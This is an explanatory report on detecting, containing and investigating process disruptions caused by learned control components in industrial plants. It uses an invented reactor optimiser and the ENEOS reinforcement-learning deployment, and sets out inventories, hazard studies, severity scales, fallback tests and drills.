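# Incident response for AI-enabled industrial systems: detecting, containing and investigating process disruptions caused by a model

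## Learned components in plants and the usual response to a plant incident

Incident response in an industrial plant means detecting a problem, limiting the damage, finding the cause and restoring production. Response plans tend to cover equipment failures and intrusions. In plants that use machine learning, a model that recommends or writes process settings can also disrupt the process, even when every instrument and machine works as designed.

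Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that monitor and control physical processes. A learned component is a part of the control or advisory system whose behaviour is fitted to data rather than written as rules. A model-caused disruption is a process upset, stoppage or loss of quality that begins with the output of a learned component.

### The layers of plant control

A hypothetical reactor, with invented numbers, shows how the layers of control fit together. The reactor is a stirred vessel whose contents should stay at 80 °C. Fluid flowing through a jacket around the vessel heats or cools the contents.

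At the bottom are the sensors and valves: a thermometer in the vessel, another in the jacket, and a valve that admits more or less hot fluid. A PID controller moves the valve. It takes the error *e*, the gap between the setpoint (the target value, here a jacket temperature) and the measurement, and computes a command *u*:

*u* = *K*p·*e* + *K*i·∫*e* d*t* + *K*d·(d*e*/d*t*)

The three *K*s are constants that an engineer tunes. The proportional term acts on the present error, the integral term on its accumulated sum and the derivative term on its rate of change. This is deterministic control, meaning that the logic is fixed and inspectable and gives the same output for the same inputs and internal state. An engineer who distrusts a PID loop can therefore work out by hand what it should have done.

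The next layer up is supervisory control, which chooses the setpoints. In the invented plant, a learned optimiser writes a new jacket-temperature setpoint every minute to keep the reactor contents at 80 °C. The fallback, meaning the deterministic or manual control that takes over from a learned component, is a second PID controller that works from the reactor temperature. Many real plants use advanced process control (APC) at this level, which is software that coordinates several loops with a mathematical model of the process.

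Operators watch all of this on the screens of a distributed control system (DCS), the plant's central control computers. They respond to alarms and can switch a control loop to manual. The reactor's high-temperature alarm sounds at 88 °C.

The safety trip is an independent protective function that forces the process to a safe state at a fixed limit, which is 95 °C for the reactor. It has its own sensor and logic, so it works whatever the optimiser and the PID loops are doing.

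### Where learned components sit

Almost every layer of a plant has learned components. Incident responders can most usefully sort them by how an error gets from the model to the physical process.

| Learned component | What it produces | How an error reaches the process |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory model | A recommended setting or repair date | An operator accepts the recommendation |
| Inspection camera | A verdict on a product | Control logic passes or rejects the item |
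| Soft sensor | An estimate of something no instrument measures in time, such as purity | A controller or an operator treats the estimate as a measurement |
| Setpoint optimiser | A target for a PID loop | The loop drives the process to the wrong target |
| Direct controller | A valve position or motor speed | The equipment moves at once |
| Language-model agent | Text, program code or commands | Depends on the tools and permissions that engineers give it |

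A component's authority is what it may change, by how much and how fast. An advisory model has no authority of its own, but an operator who accepts every recommendation without checking in effect gives it some.

Government guidance puts most of today's learned components at the low-authority end. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is joint advice from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies in seven countries. It maps uses of AI onto the Purdue model, a standard way of dividing plant networks into levels, from field devices at level 0 to business systems at levels 4 and 5. Predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3, where they flag equipment anomalies, forecast maintenance or support operators' decisions. Some local controllers also run small pre-trained models for tasks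 such as load balancing. Language models are typically used at the business levels, and CISA and its partners say they "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology.

*From AI-assisted to AI-native Industrial Control* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more ambitious use of AI, an agent that reads a task description, writes the control program and deploys it. The paper calls direct real-time control by AI "a proposition fraught with risk", and in its design the agent produces deterministic code to run the equipment. The demonstration was much simpler than a plant, with three coloured LEDs standing in for a conveyor motor, a sensor and a robot arm. The design still complicates the table above, because an error in a program written by a language model could cause a disruption weeks after the model last ran, and the program would look like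 any other.

### A learned controller in routine production

The highest level of authority is in commercial use at an ENEOS Materials plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, which makes butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. Neither PID control nor APC had worked on one of the plant's distillation columns. Operators adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes to keep the column's liquid level steady while recovering as much waste heat as possible, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*.

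The automation company Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology had developed an algorithm for such problems, Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error against a numerical score. The project team trained it on a simulator of the plant. Engineers then reviewed its behaviour, and for six months operators read its recommendations and typed in the ones they accepted. After that, the model controlled the valves directly for 35 consecutive days in January and February 2022. Following about another year of operation, Yokogawa (2023) announced its formal adoption and described it as the first reinforcement-learning system in the world to be formally adopted for direct control of a plant. The claim to be first is based on a survey of public material by the research firm IoT Analytics. Yokogawa also reported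 that the plant used 40% less steam than under manual control and remained stable through temperature swings of about 40 °C between winter and summer.

The system was still running in 2026. At Yokogawa's users' conference that year, Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, said it had run for more than four years without model-related problems, according to Control Global. This record is encouraging, but it comes entirely from the customer and the vendor. Yokogawa sponsored the coverage, which includes no log of stoppages or manual takeovers that an outsider could check.

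For incident response, the safeguards matter more than the savings. Rule-based limits constrain the model, the DCS alarms and interlocks (fixed logic that blocks or stops unsafe actions) stay active, and operators can stop the AI and return to conventional control. Sakura's principle was that the model should never be the only safety barrier.

In *"A world's first" is now routine*, a case study by the vendor, Yokogawa, plant staff recall that operators telephoned several times during the 35-day run to ask whether they could stop the AI. It was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. Nothing was wrong on those occasions. Unfamiliar behaviour was normal for this controller, so operators could not tell from that alone whether it had failed. Phoning for permission also takes time, which operators might not have in a faster process.

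Published accounts of the best-known deployment also leave it unclear which version of the model was running when. The 2023 announcement lists as a benefit that "the same AI control model could remain in use" after modifications during a maintenance shutdown, but the case study describes a new, more stable version that started in April 2022, after the shutdown. The two passages may use "model" in different senses or refer to different changes. After an incident, an investigator would have to know exactly which version was running on which day.

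### The conventional response cycle

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a widely used template for incident response. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (SP 800-61r3; Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) arranges the work under six functions. Govern, Identify and Protect are the continuing preparation, in which an organisation sets policy, understands its risks and puts safeguards in place. Detect, Respond and Recover are the response itself, in which a team finds and analyses a possible compromise, acts on it and restores what it affected. Teams apply lessons to all six functions as the lessons emerge, without waiting for a review at the end.

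The publication deliberately leaves out most practical instructions because, Nelson and colleagues explain, methods now change too often and differ too much between organisations for one static document to hold them. A newer NIST draft, *Responding to and Recovering from a Cyber Attack* (Powell, Pease and colleagues, 2026; draft SP 1800-41, open for comment until 8 July 2026), gives worked examples for factories, using three simulated attacks on a small production line in a laboratory in Maryland. In each example, someone notices a problem and reports it, and technical staff decide whether it is an ordinary fault. If they suspect an attack, management activates a response team, which isolates the affected machines, collects evidence and removes the intruder. The team then restores the systems from backups it knows to be good.

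In the first scenario, an infected USB stick corrupts an operator's screen, and the team replaces the hardware and reloads its software. In the second, an intruder copies production data while the production line keeps running.

The third comes closest to a model-caused disruption. An intruder with stolen credentials changes a single value in the programmable logic controller (PLC), the industrial computer that runs the conveyor. The value sets which product the line makes, and the new setting is valid. But the feeder holds parts for a different product, so the line throws them on the floor. On the second day the operator asks the site's physical-security staff to review the camera footage. It shows only the operator touching the control screen, and the operator receives a formal reprimand for a mistake they did not make. On the third day an engineer starts recording the product selection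 in the historian, the plant database that stores process measurements over time, and sees that the selection has been changing while the factory is unstaffed. The security team opens a ticket on the fourth day, having found nothing suspicious in its alerts. Staff catch the intruder's connection only by staying through the normally unstaffed shift to watch for it.

### Where the usual plan goes wrong

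That fictional factory lost four days because of a wrong setting that an intruder had caused. If there were no intruder, responders following the plan would have even less evidence to use.

The first step in the NIST cycle is to decide whether an incident has occurred. Nelson and colleagues cover only adverse cybersecurity events, and they define an incident as something that jeopardises information or an information system "without lawful authority", or that violates the law or security policy. Every example they give involves an attacker. A learned optimiser that writes a bad setpoint has lawful authority, because engineers gave it an account and permission to write, so the reactor could overheat without the event counting as an incident.

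The event would then count as a technical fault. In the workflow that Powell and colleagues use, technical faults go to technical support, which closes the ticket. Maintenance staff would look for a broken part, although no part is broken.

Plants' process-safety and maintenance procedures cover some, but not all, of the model-caused disruptions that cybersecurity plans were never meant to handle. The safety trip protects the reactor from overheating, whatever the cause. But a trip is an expensive way to discover a problem, and it may reveal little about its origin. It also covers only the dangers for which engineers set a limit, so a model can spoil the product for a week without triggering it.

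The next assumption is that if the devices are working properly, the process is too. In the reactor's failure, the optimiser begins to raise the jacket setpoint, and the contents warm by 0.5 °C a minute. The thermometers read correctly, the valve moves to the position its controller sets, and the jacket settles at each new target, so a technician who tests every device will find no fault.

The arithmetic is unforgiving:

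- The reactor starts at 80 °C and reaches the alarm at 88 °C after 8 ÷ 0.5 = 16 minutes.
- It reaches the trip at 95 °C after 15 ÷ 0.5 = 30 minutes.
- Operators who learn of the trouble from the alarm have 14 minutes to understand it and act.

By the time the alarm sounds, the optimiser has written about 16 setpoints, each of which may have looked reasonable next to the one before. The assumed steady rate probably overstates the time available, because a reaction that gives off heat usually speeds up as it warms.

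Security teams may find recovery from backup the hardest assumption to give up, because it works so well against tampering. In the conveyor scenario, the team resets the PLC, reloads a known-good program, compares checksums (short codes that reveal any change to a file) and accepts an outage of about four hours. The reload is a precaution, since the intruder has not changed the program, and the team deals with the cause by disabling the stolen account.

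Restoring a learned component from backup can leave the fault in place or make it worse. A checksum proves that the restored file matches the saved one, but if the saved model overheated the reactor, an identical copy will produce the same setpoints from the same inputs. The plant may also have changed since engineers fitted the model, through changes such as a fouled jacket, a new feedstock or a recalibrated thermometer. This is drift, a gradual change in the process, its instruments or its data that makes a model less accurate, and restoring the old file does not reverse it. Rollback, which means replacing the current model with an earlier version, helps if the latest update introduced the fault. If drift is to blame, the earlier version may fit the plant even less well. Staff at Yokkaichi told Yokogawa that they could go straight back to the current model if a planned new one didn't work.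 That plan is sound for a bad update, provided the column has not changed in the meantime.

### What the joint guidance asks for

CISA and its partners recognise most of this in their December 2025 guidance. They list model drift and the difficulty of explaining a model's output among the risks to OT, and warn that when AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before operators notice them. They ask plant owners to set thresholds for reverting to non-AI systems, for instance when a model's outputs fall below performance or safety limits, and to have failsafe mechanisms that return any AI-enabled process to traditional automation or manual operation. Existing safety and incident procedures should cover the new ways an AI system can fail and how to bypass or replace it, and the incident response plan should include steps for AI failures as well as attacks on the AI. Owners should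 also log the inputs and outputs of AI components under an identity distinct from any ordinary user or machine account.

These are the right demands, but they are all voluntary and come with very little procedure. The three paragraphs on failsafe mechanisms give no method for choosing a threshold. An operator responding to the reactor's alarm would not learn from them who may order the switch to the PID controller, what state that controller must be in before it takes over, or what evidence to save first. The worked example of monitoring covers a predictive-maintenance system that can only read plant data and cannot move a valve.

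Some of this lack of detail is unavoidable, because the agencies were writing for dams, power grids and chemical works at once, and they point out that each sector has its own safe states and procedures. But it leaves each plant to work out the specifics, from the switching arrangement to the wording of the alarm, with few published failures to learn from.

### The public record

No well-documented public case of a plant disruption that began with a learned controller has so far turned up in guidance documents, vendor material or general searches. These searches did not systematically cover incident databases or the reports of accident investigation boards, which may well contain a case under another name.

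There are good reasons why incidents would go unpublished. Many would hurt nobody. If an operator switches the invented reactor to its fallback two minutes after the alarm, the plant loses a batch at most, and the event can easily stay in an internal log. The owner has customers to reassure and the vendor has a product to sell, so neither gains much by publishing. A plant may also record the wrong cause. If the engineer in the conveyor scenario had not looked at the controller's settings, the plant would have recorded the cause as a careless operator. Investigators can easily make the same mistake with a learned component, because they look for broken parts and intruders, find neither, and are left with the person on shift as the obvious explanation.

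The lack of public cases may also be partly because few failures have happened. If Yokogawa's claim is right, reinforcement learning was first formally adopted for direct plant control only in 2023, so there may have been few such controllers to fail, and the one at Yokkaichi works inside tight limits. There isn't enough public evidence to distinguish between these explanations. A plant therefore can't get a failure rate for its risk assessment from the public record, and the lack of cases doesn't mean the rate is zero.

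## Preparing the plan: inventory, severity, authority and drills

There is no public failure rate to work from, so a plant has to prepare from what it knows about its own models and process. Most of this work has to be done before anything goes wrong, because an operator facing an upset may have only minutes and shouldn't spend them finding out which server writes the setpoint or who has the authority to stop it.

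### What the generic AI playbooks cover

Some incident response templates already exist, including one for AI systems in general from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), a project of the standards body OASIS Open. CoSAI released this template, the *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0*, in November 2025 (OASIS Open, *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Two Actionable Frameworks for AI Model Signing*, 2025). Parts of it apply to industrial plants. In its summary, *Defending AI Systems*, the coalition advises teams to watch for unexpected drift and to consider in advance when they would return to an earlier version of a model.

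The sample playbooks are less useful here, because all five deal with attacks. The reading list *Incident Response* gives the attacks as poisoned training data, prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in text that a language model reads), false entries in an AI agent's memory, poisoned reference documents and stolen credentials. The optimiser on the invented reactor reads temperatures and has no prompt, memory or documents. Someone could still poison its training data or steal its account, but none of the playbooks covers an optimiser that overheats the reactor without being attacked.

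Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reached a similar conclusion about the whole field. The team, from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, reviewed 226 publications on AI security in critical infrastructure and judged AI-specific incident playbooks to be still "nascent". They say that guidance calls for monitoring and human oversight but doesn't explain how operators should escalate a decision, activate a fallback or quarantine a model while the plant keeps running. The review concerns large general-purpose models and includes safety failures only where they overlap with security, so it doesn't cover a small optimiser that fails without an attacker. However, their criticism of existing guidance applies to that case at least as well.

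Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 leaders and experts to rank areas of work. Incident playbooks came third for cost-effectiveness but weren't among the ten most important. Microsoft argues that most fundamentals of incident response still hold for AI, such as putting containment first and communicating openly. If that is right, a plant can add a few pages to its existing response plan, which should start with a list of its models.

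### One entry in the inventory

An inventory entry should let a person who has never seen the model stop it safely. For the invented optimiser, it might look like this:

| Field | Entry (invented) |
|---|---|
| Version | 4.2, in service since 3 March, with the file's checksum |
| Inputs | Reactor temperature, jacket temperature and feed flow, all read through the historian |
| Output | A jacket-temperature setpoint, once a minute |
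| Write path | Optimiser server, then plant gateway, then DCS, under the optimiser's own account |
| Authority | Jacket setpoint between 60 and 120 °C, moving at most 1 °C per write |
| Owner | A named process-control engineer and a named deputy |
| Vendor | Support number, hours of cover, and whether the vendor can change the model remotely |
| Fallback | PID controller working from the reactor temperature |
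| Last fallback test | 14 months ago, at low load |

A dated version line would have settled which model was running at Yokkaichi after the shutdown. The owner has to be a person rather than a department, so that responders know whom to call at any hour. The last line of this entry already shows a problem, because nobody has tried the fallback in over a year, and never at full production.

Engineers should also calculate the total change that the authority line allows. The line limits each write to 1 °C but doesn't cap the total change per hour, so the optimiser can raise the jacket temperature by 16 °C in the 16 minutes before the high-temperature alarm sounds. Engineers are more likely to notice the missing cap on a single page than in the configuration of a control system.

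### Why the write path comes first

The write path is the chain of accounts, software and network connections through which a model's output reaches a controller. Without this path, the worst a model can do is mislead someone. If the path exists but nobody has recorded it, the model has authority that nobody at the plant decided to give it.

The SANS Institute, which trains security staff, surveyed industrial organisations about AI in 2026. According to Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one* (2026), 37% had deployed or were piloting AI for automation, production optimisation or process control. Among deployments already in operation, 26% could write data or commands back to the control system, most of them through a cloud connection. Another 26% of respondents were unsure whether their setup could. So in about half the cases, the AI could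 change something in the plant or the respondent couldn't rule it out.

Michael Hoffman, the SANS instructor who wrote the report, points to divided responsibility. A typical system involves an AI platform, a cloud host and an automation vendor, and no single party documents whether the combination can send commands to the controllers. The exact percentages deserve some caution because the published coverage gives no sample size and the co-presenter named in the announcement of the results, SANS Institute's *AI Threats to OT and ICS Security* (2026), comes from the security vendor OPSWAT. A separate survey, sponsored by two other security vendors, had a similar result. Nozomi Networks' *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026) reports that only 11.9% of respondents had formally mapped which AI-driven decisions could directly affect physical processes, safety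 systems or continued operation.

An engineer should trace the path backwards from the controller. For the reactor, the engineer lists every account that can change the jacket setpoint and follows each one to the machine that uses it. Then, in a planned window, the engineer disables the optimiser's account and checks that the setpoint stops moving. This is harder than starting from the vendor's diagram, but it can find connections the diagram omits.

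Network rules help with connections that nobody approved. Under the ISA/IEC 62443 standards for industrial security, a plant divides its network into zones and blocks any traffic between them that it hasn't explicitly allowed. In Food Engineering's *Control AI Access in the OT Environment*, Scott Reynolds, a past president of the International Society of Automation, says that plants following the standards should have "little risk from embedded AI". His point holds for an AI feature that tries to contact an outside server. But the plant has allowed the reactor optimiser's connection, so a firewall will let its setpoints through even when they are bad.

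Hoffman therefore recommends checks between the AI and the controller:

- reject values outside the equipment's limits;
- cap how fast a value may change;
- flag anything outside the normal operating range;
- require a person to approve safety-related changes.

In the reactor's failure, the first two checks would not help, because the jacket can withstand 120 °C and every step is within the cap, but the third would. Suppose the jacket normally runs at 85 °C and engineers set the top of its normal range at 95 °C. At 1 °C a minute, the optimiser would reach that boundary after 10 minutes, when the contents are at 85 °C, so the flag would come about six minutes before the temperature alarm. Equipment limits are the easiest to find because the manufacturer prints them, but they protect only the jacket.

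### Adding the model to the hazard study

Chemical plants commonly review hazards in a structured study, in which a team goes through the process one piece of equipment at a time. The team asks what would happen if a temperature, flow or pressure were too high, too low or absent, and writes down the causes, consequences and safeguards. The causes should include learned components.

Koelemij (2026), a consultant with more than 45 years in process automation, writes in *Why Protecting the AI Is Not the Same as Protecting the Process* that AI safety work mostly tries to make the model trustworthy. Process safety engineers instead assume that operators, controllers, software and sensors can all eventually be wrong, and check whether the process stays safe anyway. He argues that the risk comes from a model's authority more than its capability. A hazard team should therefore ask what the model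 can change, under which conditions, and how short the path is from its decision to a physical consequence. The article is one expert's opinion and has no data behind it, but the argument is good.

This approach also gets around the missing failure rate, because a team can assume that each failure happens and check what is left to stop it. Five failure modes cover most of what a process model can do wrong:

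| Failure mode | How it could happen in the invented reactor | A safeguard outside the model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong output from healthy inputs | A new feedstock behaves unlike the data used to fit the optimiser, which raises the jacket setpoint | Limits in the DCS on range, step and total change per hour |
| Bad input accepted | The reactor thermometer reads 10 °C low | Comparison with a separate thermometer |
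| Stale output | The optimiser's server freezes and the DCS holds the last setpoint | A DCS timer that moves control to the fallback |
| Oscillation | The optimiser corrects again before the last correction has taken effect | A minimum wait between changes of direction |
| Slow drift | Scale builds up inside the jacket over months | A regular check against a heat-balance calculation |

Stale output is easy to overlook because a setpoint that stays at 85 °C for an hour could mean either a stable process or a failed server. The optimiser should send a counter with each setpoint, and the DCS timer should monitor it. If the counter stops advancing for, say, three minutes, the fallback takes over.

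Oscillation comes from a timing mismatch. The optimiser writes a new setpoint every minute, but a large vessel may take ten minutes to respond to a change in the jacket. If the fitted model underestimates that delay, the optimiser will keep adding heat because the earlier heat has not yet affected the reading, and then keep removing it. Each setpoint looks reasonable given the latest reading.

The row on bad inputs shows why a model and its safeguard must not share a sensor. Suppose the thermometer reads 10 °C low and the optimiser holds the reading at 80 °C, so the contents are really at 90 °C. If the high-temperature alarm uses the same thermometer and is set to 88 °C, it won't sound until the contents reach 98 °C. The trip has its own sensor, so if the temperature rises, it will shut the reactor down at a true 95 °C, without any alarm and while the operator's screen shows 85 °C.

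Switching off the optimiser won't help in this case, because the fallback PID controller reads the same thermometer. It will hold the reading at 80 °C while the contents stay at 90 °C. A team that lists the PID controller as the safeguard for every row will miss this problem unless someone writes the sensor's tag number next to each safeguard. The cheapest remedy is probably to add a read-only display of the trip sensor's reading to the operator's screen, and to raise an alarm when the two temperature readings differ by more than a few degrees.

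Data paths can cause the same problem even when the sensors are healthy. In the inventory, the optimiser is listed as getting its inputs through the historian. If the screen that engineers use to supervise it also reads from the historian, a frozen data feed will keep giving both an on-target reading of 80 °C, whatever the actual temperature. At least one check needs a direct connection to the instrument.

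The separation has to cover permissions too. Koelemij would forbid any AI or optimisation system to modify shutdown logic, change trip settings, suppress safety functions or bypass independent safeguards. He also warns that a compromised system could move setpoints, delay maintenance or alter alarm priorities in small, plausible steps. He is describing an attack, but a badly fitted model could make the same changes by accident. On the reactor, the optimiser's account should have permission to write only the jacket setpoint.

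### A severity scale in consequences and minutes

An operator learns almost nothing from a severity scale that calls a 5% rise in prediction error minor and a 20% rise major, because the same error is harmless in a model that recommends repair dates and dangerous in one that controls a reactor's heating. Response plans can easily inherit such scales from the teams that build models, who tend to judge them by accuracy.

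The two quantities that matter are what will happen if the trend continues and how long it will take. A rough estimate of the remaining time needs only a subtraction and a division:

*t* = (*L* − *T*) / *r*

*L* is the relevant limit, *T* the present temperature and *r* the rate of rise. If the contents are at 84 °C and warming by 0.5 °C a minute, they will reach the 95 °C trip in (95 − 84) ÷ 0.5 = 22 minutes. Heat from the reaction could shorten that time, so the operator should repeat the calculation every few minutes and treat a borderline result as the more serious case.

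For the invented reactor, the plant might combine the two in a grid:

| If the trend continues | More than 8 hours left | 30 minutes to 8 hours | Less than 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra energy use or slightly lower yield | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A lost batch or a stopped line | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| A safety trip, damaged equipment or injury | 2 | 3 | 4 |

At level 1, the model's owner investigates on the next working day. At level 2, the supervisor and the owner decide what to do before the shift ends. At level 3, the operator switches to the fallback. Level 4 adds preparation for a shutdown in case the fallback doesn't work. The reactor at 84 °C is at level 4. If it were warming by 0.02 °C a minute, the trip would be 550 minutes away, a little over nine hours, and the same fault would be at level 2. A plant with faster equipment would need much shorter time ranges in the columns.

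Setting these levels requires knowing how long the response takes. Thapa and colleagues make response time one of their main criteria. They observe that research papers usually report a detector's accuracy, but what matters in critical infrastructure is the time from the start of unsafe behaviour to effective containment. That includes checking the alert, interpreting it, getting approval and confirming that the danger has passed. If a plant needs 12 minutes for all of this after someone notices the problem, an operator who notices with 22 minutes left has 10 minutes to spare, while one who waits for the alarm at 88 °C, with 14 minutes left, has 2.

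Stoppages need a place on the scale even when nobody is at risk. At a GE Appliances plant in Georgia, cameras with AI inspect products on the line, and if one spots an anomaly such as the wrong gasket on an oven, the system stops that part of the line and plays loud music. In NPR's *'It can outthink me'*, Bill Good, the company's vice president of manufacturing, puts the cost of halting a single assembly line at $300 to $500 a minute. Suppose a camera stops a line over a gasket that is perfectly good, and staff take 40 minutes to convince themselves of it:

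- 40 × $300 = $12,000
- 40 × $500 = $20,000

One such stop a week would cost between $624,000 and about $1 million a year. GE Appliances has not reported any false stop of this kind. The rate is an executive's estimate for one company's lines, so a plant should substitute its own rate.

The example also shows that accuracy alone is a poor measure of disruption. A hypothetical camera that checks 2,000 ovens a day and wrongly rejects one in every 1,000 is 99.9% accurate on good ovens, but it stops the line twice a day. Whether that is a nuisance or a serious loss depends on how quickly someone on the floor can overrule the camera.

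### Who may switch the model off

A SANS Institute article based on fieldwork at factories, substations, ports and other sites reports that delays in incidents and exercises often come from uncertainty over who leads containment and who may isolate a control system. Thapa and colleagues write that authority over the fallback, among other responsibilities, can also remain unclear when a company has to reconcile separate rules for cybersecurity, safety, procurement and AI.

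The model's owner understands the model best and is the least likely to switch it off unnecessarily. But the owner works office hours, may be in another building or country, and has usually spent months persuading colleagues that the model works. A shift supervisor is on site and can weigh the effect on the rest of the plant, but may also be dealing with the same upset elsewhere. The operator is already watching the screen but, like the operators who telephoned at Yokkaichi, may want to stop a model that is working correctly in an unfamiliar way.

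How readily operators should switch off the optimiser depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Suppose a needless switch-off of the hypothetical optimiser costs $500 in extra energy and lower yield before someone turns it back on, while a safety trip costs $50,000 in lost product and cleaning. The plant would then break even if operators' quick action prevented one trip for every 100 needless switch-offs. At 20 needless switch-offs a year, which would cost $10,000, they would need to prevent one trip every five years.

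With numbers like these, any operator should be able to switch the model off without asking, and tell the supervisor afterwards. Turning it back on isn't urgent, so it can require approval from both the owner and the supervisor.

The best objection is that switching off the model is not always safe. An untested fallback may upset the process more than the model did, and in some phases, such as a start-up, any change of controller could be risky. A needless switch-off might then cost far more than $500, which could reverse the arithmetic. I would take this as a reason to repair the fallback, because being unable to switch off the model safely is a bigger problem than an overcautious operator. Where a risky phase is unavoidable, the plan should name it and give the operator a different action, such as holding the present setpoint while the supervisor comes to the control room.

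Operators may hesitate to switch off a model even with written permission, especially if they have seen a colleague wrongly blamed. In NIST's conveyor scenario, the factory reprimanded an operator for a change that an intruder had made. Managers can counter this hesitation by reviewing needless switch-offs to learn about the model and leaving them out of the operator's appraisal. They should also make sure the switch works locally, by closing the write path inside the DCS. Most of the write-capable systems in the SANS survey reached the plant through a cloud connection, and an off button on the vendor's web page is of little use if that connection has failed.

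### How a fallback decays

An unused fallback gets worse because the process around it changes, for example when scale builds up inside the hypothetical reactor's jacket.

The heat that flows from the jacket into the contents is

*Q* = *U*·*A*·(*T*jacket − *T*contents)

where *A* is the area of the wall and *U* measures how easily heat passes through it. When the jacket was clean, it had to be 5 °C hotter than the contents to supply enough heat, so it ran at 85 °C. Scale insulates the wall. If it halves *U* over a year, the difference has to double to 10 °C, and the jacket has to run at 90 °C. The optimiser makes the change in steps too small for anyone to notice, and the contents stay at 80 °C throughout.

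Engineers tuned the fallback PID controller for the clean jacket. Scale has since halved the effect of each jacket setpoint change on the contents, so the controller corrects upsets too weakly and the temperature drifts further before recovering. Retuning solves the problem until maintenance staff remove the scale. The controller's corrections are then twice as strong as intended, and the temperature may oscillate. The fallback therefore needs a check after every cleaning as well as at fixed intervals.

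The operators' knowledge is also out of date, because the optimiser has moved the operating point. Someone who ran the reactor by hand a year ago remembers setting the jacket to 85 °C. If they enter that today, the contents will receive half the heat they need and start to cool. Newer staff may never have run the reactor by hand. Unless somebody puts the current setting on the screen, it is recorded only in the historian.

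SANS Institute surveyed 696 practitioners for its *SANS 2026 State of ICS/OT Security Survey Insights*. Only 15% said their critical processes could sustain safe production in manual mode for more than 48 hours, according to Help Net Security's *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack*. Another 34% said they were partially capable, and 40% didn't know.

Manual mode in the survey means working without the DCS or SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition, the equivalent system for equipment spread over a wide area). That is harder than switching from the optimiser to a PID controller, because an operator who has lost only the optimiser still has both. More than 15% of plants could probably manage that switch. The 40% who didn't know are more worrying, because an organisation that had recently tried manual operation would have some idea.

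Senior staff were much more confident. SANS asked a smaller group of security leaders a related question about a complete compromise of the company's ordinary IT. All of them expected their plants to keep running, 62% temporarily on manual controls. Yet only 14% reported routine technical testing. The skill may also rest with very few people, as 68% of respondents said that losing one or two veteran employees would delay the response or create a severe operational risk.

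The surest way to keep a fallback usable is to run on it for a few hours every month at normal load, with a different operator each time, and to record the date and result in the inventory. During those hours the plant loses some production and some of the savings that justified the model, which is presumably why the test gets postponed. Practising on a simulator can avoid some of these losses, provided someone updates it when the reactor's jacket fouls so that it still matches the real reactor.

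### A drill on the example reactor

The SANS Institute recommends quarterly exercises for control-system incidents, with engineers closely involved, and reports that a quarter of facilities hold them that often. Dean Parsons, the SANS instructor who wrote the recommendation, points out that an incident can look contained to people watching the computers while setpoints in the plant are still changing. He reports that in the 2025 survey, organisations that involved engineers, operators and field technicians were almost twice as likely to show readiness for threats that affect safety. This is a correlation, and well-run companies may be more likely both to involve these staff and to be prepared.

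Industrial exercises are least likely to require the people who would have to run the process. The small sample of leaders in the 2026 survey said that their exercises require IT security staff in 83% of cases, the OT security team in 71%, and plant managers, frontline engineers and operators in only 58%. SANS now advises companies to test their plans at least once a year with the operators who would run manual mode, according to Infosecurity Magazine (2026).

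For the invented reactor, a useful drill runs on a training copy of the DCS connected to a simulator. The shift operator, the supervisor, a maintenance technician, the optimiser's owner and someone from security take part from wherever they would normally be. This matters especially for the owner, because having them in the room would hide the delay in reaching them. The facilitator tells participants beforehand only that there will be an exercise that day.

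The simulator starts with the contents at 80 °C. At minute zero the facilitator replaces the optimiser's output with a setpoint that rises by 1 °C a minute, and the contents begin to warm by 0.5 °C a minute. All the simulated instruments work. An observer writes down four times:

| Stage | What ends it | Duration (invented result) | Contents at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Someone reports that the process is misbehaving | 16 min | 88 °C |
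| Decide | The operator chooses to switch to the fallback | 5 min | 90.5 °C |
| Transfer | The PID controller is in charge and the optimiser can no longer write | 1 min | 91 °C |
| Stabilise | The contents stop getting warmer | 6 min | 92.5 °C |

The temperature keeps rising at the full rate until the transfer. If the rise then slows evenly to zero over six minutes, it averages 0.25 °C a minute and adds another 1.5 °C. The temperature then peaks at 92.5 °C, which is 2.5 °C below the trip.

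Small changes use up that margin. If the operator had needed the owner's permission and the call had taken six minutes, the contents would have been at 94 °C at the transfer, and the trip would have shut the reactor down during the last stage. With a fouled jacket and the old tuning, stabilising might take 12 minutes instead of 6, and the temperature would peak at 94 °C. Either delay is easy to dismiss, but the two together would cause a trip several minutes before the operator could stabilise the reactor.

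Later drills should change the fault. In one, the thermometer reads low, and the team has to notice that switching to the fallback does not correct the problem. In another, the optimiser behaves unusually but correctly, perhaps because the simulated feed is colder than usual. An operator who switches it off has still followed the rules, and the observer records how long the process took to settle and what the switch would have cost in real operation.

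The times also show where to spend money, which in this case is on detecting the problem earlier. The team took 16 minutes to notice it because everyone was waiting for the high-temperature alarm, then another 12 minutes to stop the rise. A faster decision might save only two or three of those 12 minutes.

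## Detecting that a model is disturbing the process

In the drill on the invented reactor, the optimiser's setpoints and the hot-fluid valve were moving for 16 minutes before the high-temperature alarm sounded, but no alarm covered them. A plant can get an earlier warning by monitoring the model's inputs, its outputs, the gap between the process and its target, and how often operators overrule the model.

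### Why ordinary alarms come late

Conventional alarms sound when a measurement leaves a fixed range or a device reports a fault. A bad setpoint causes neither at first. When the optimiser raises the jacket setpoint by 1 °C, the jacket's PID controller opens the hot-fluid valve until the jacket is 1 °C warmer. The controller's error then returns almost to zero, so an alarm on that error does not sound.

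This can continue until the valve is fully open. The jacket then falls behind its setpoint and the error starts to grow. On the reactor, that may not happen before the trip. The jacket only has to warm from 85 to 115 °C in the 30 minutes before the trip, and if the valve can supply that much heat, it won't reach its limit.

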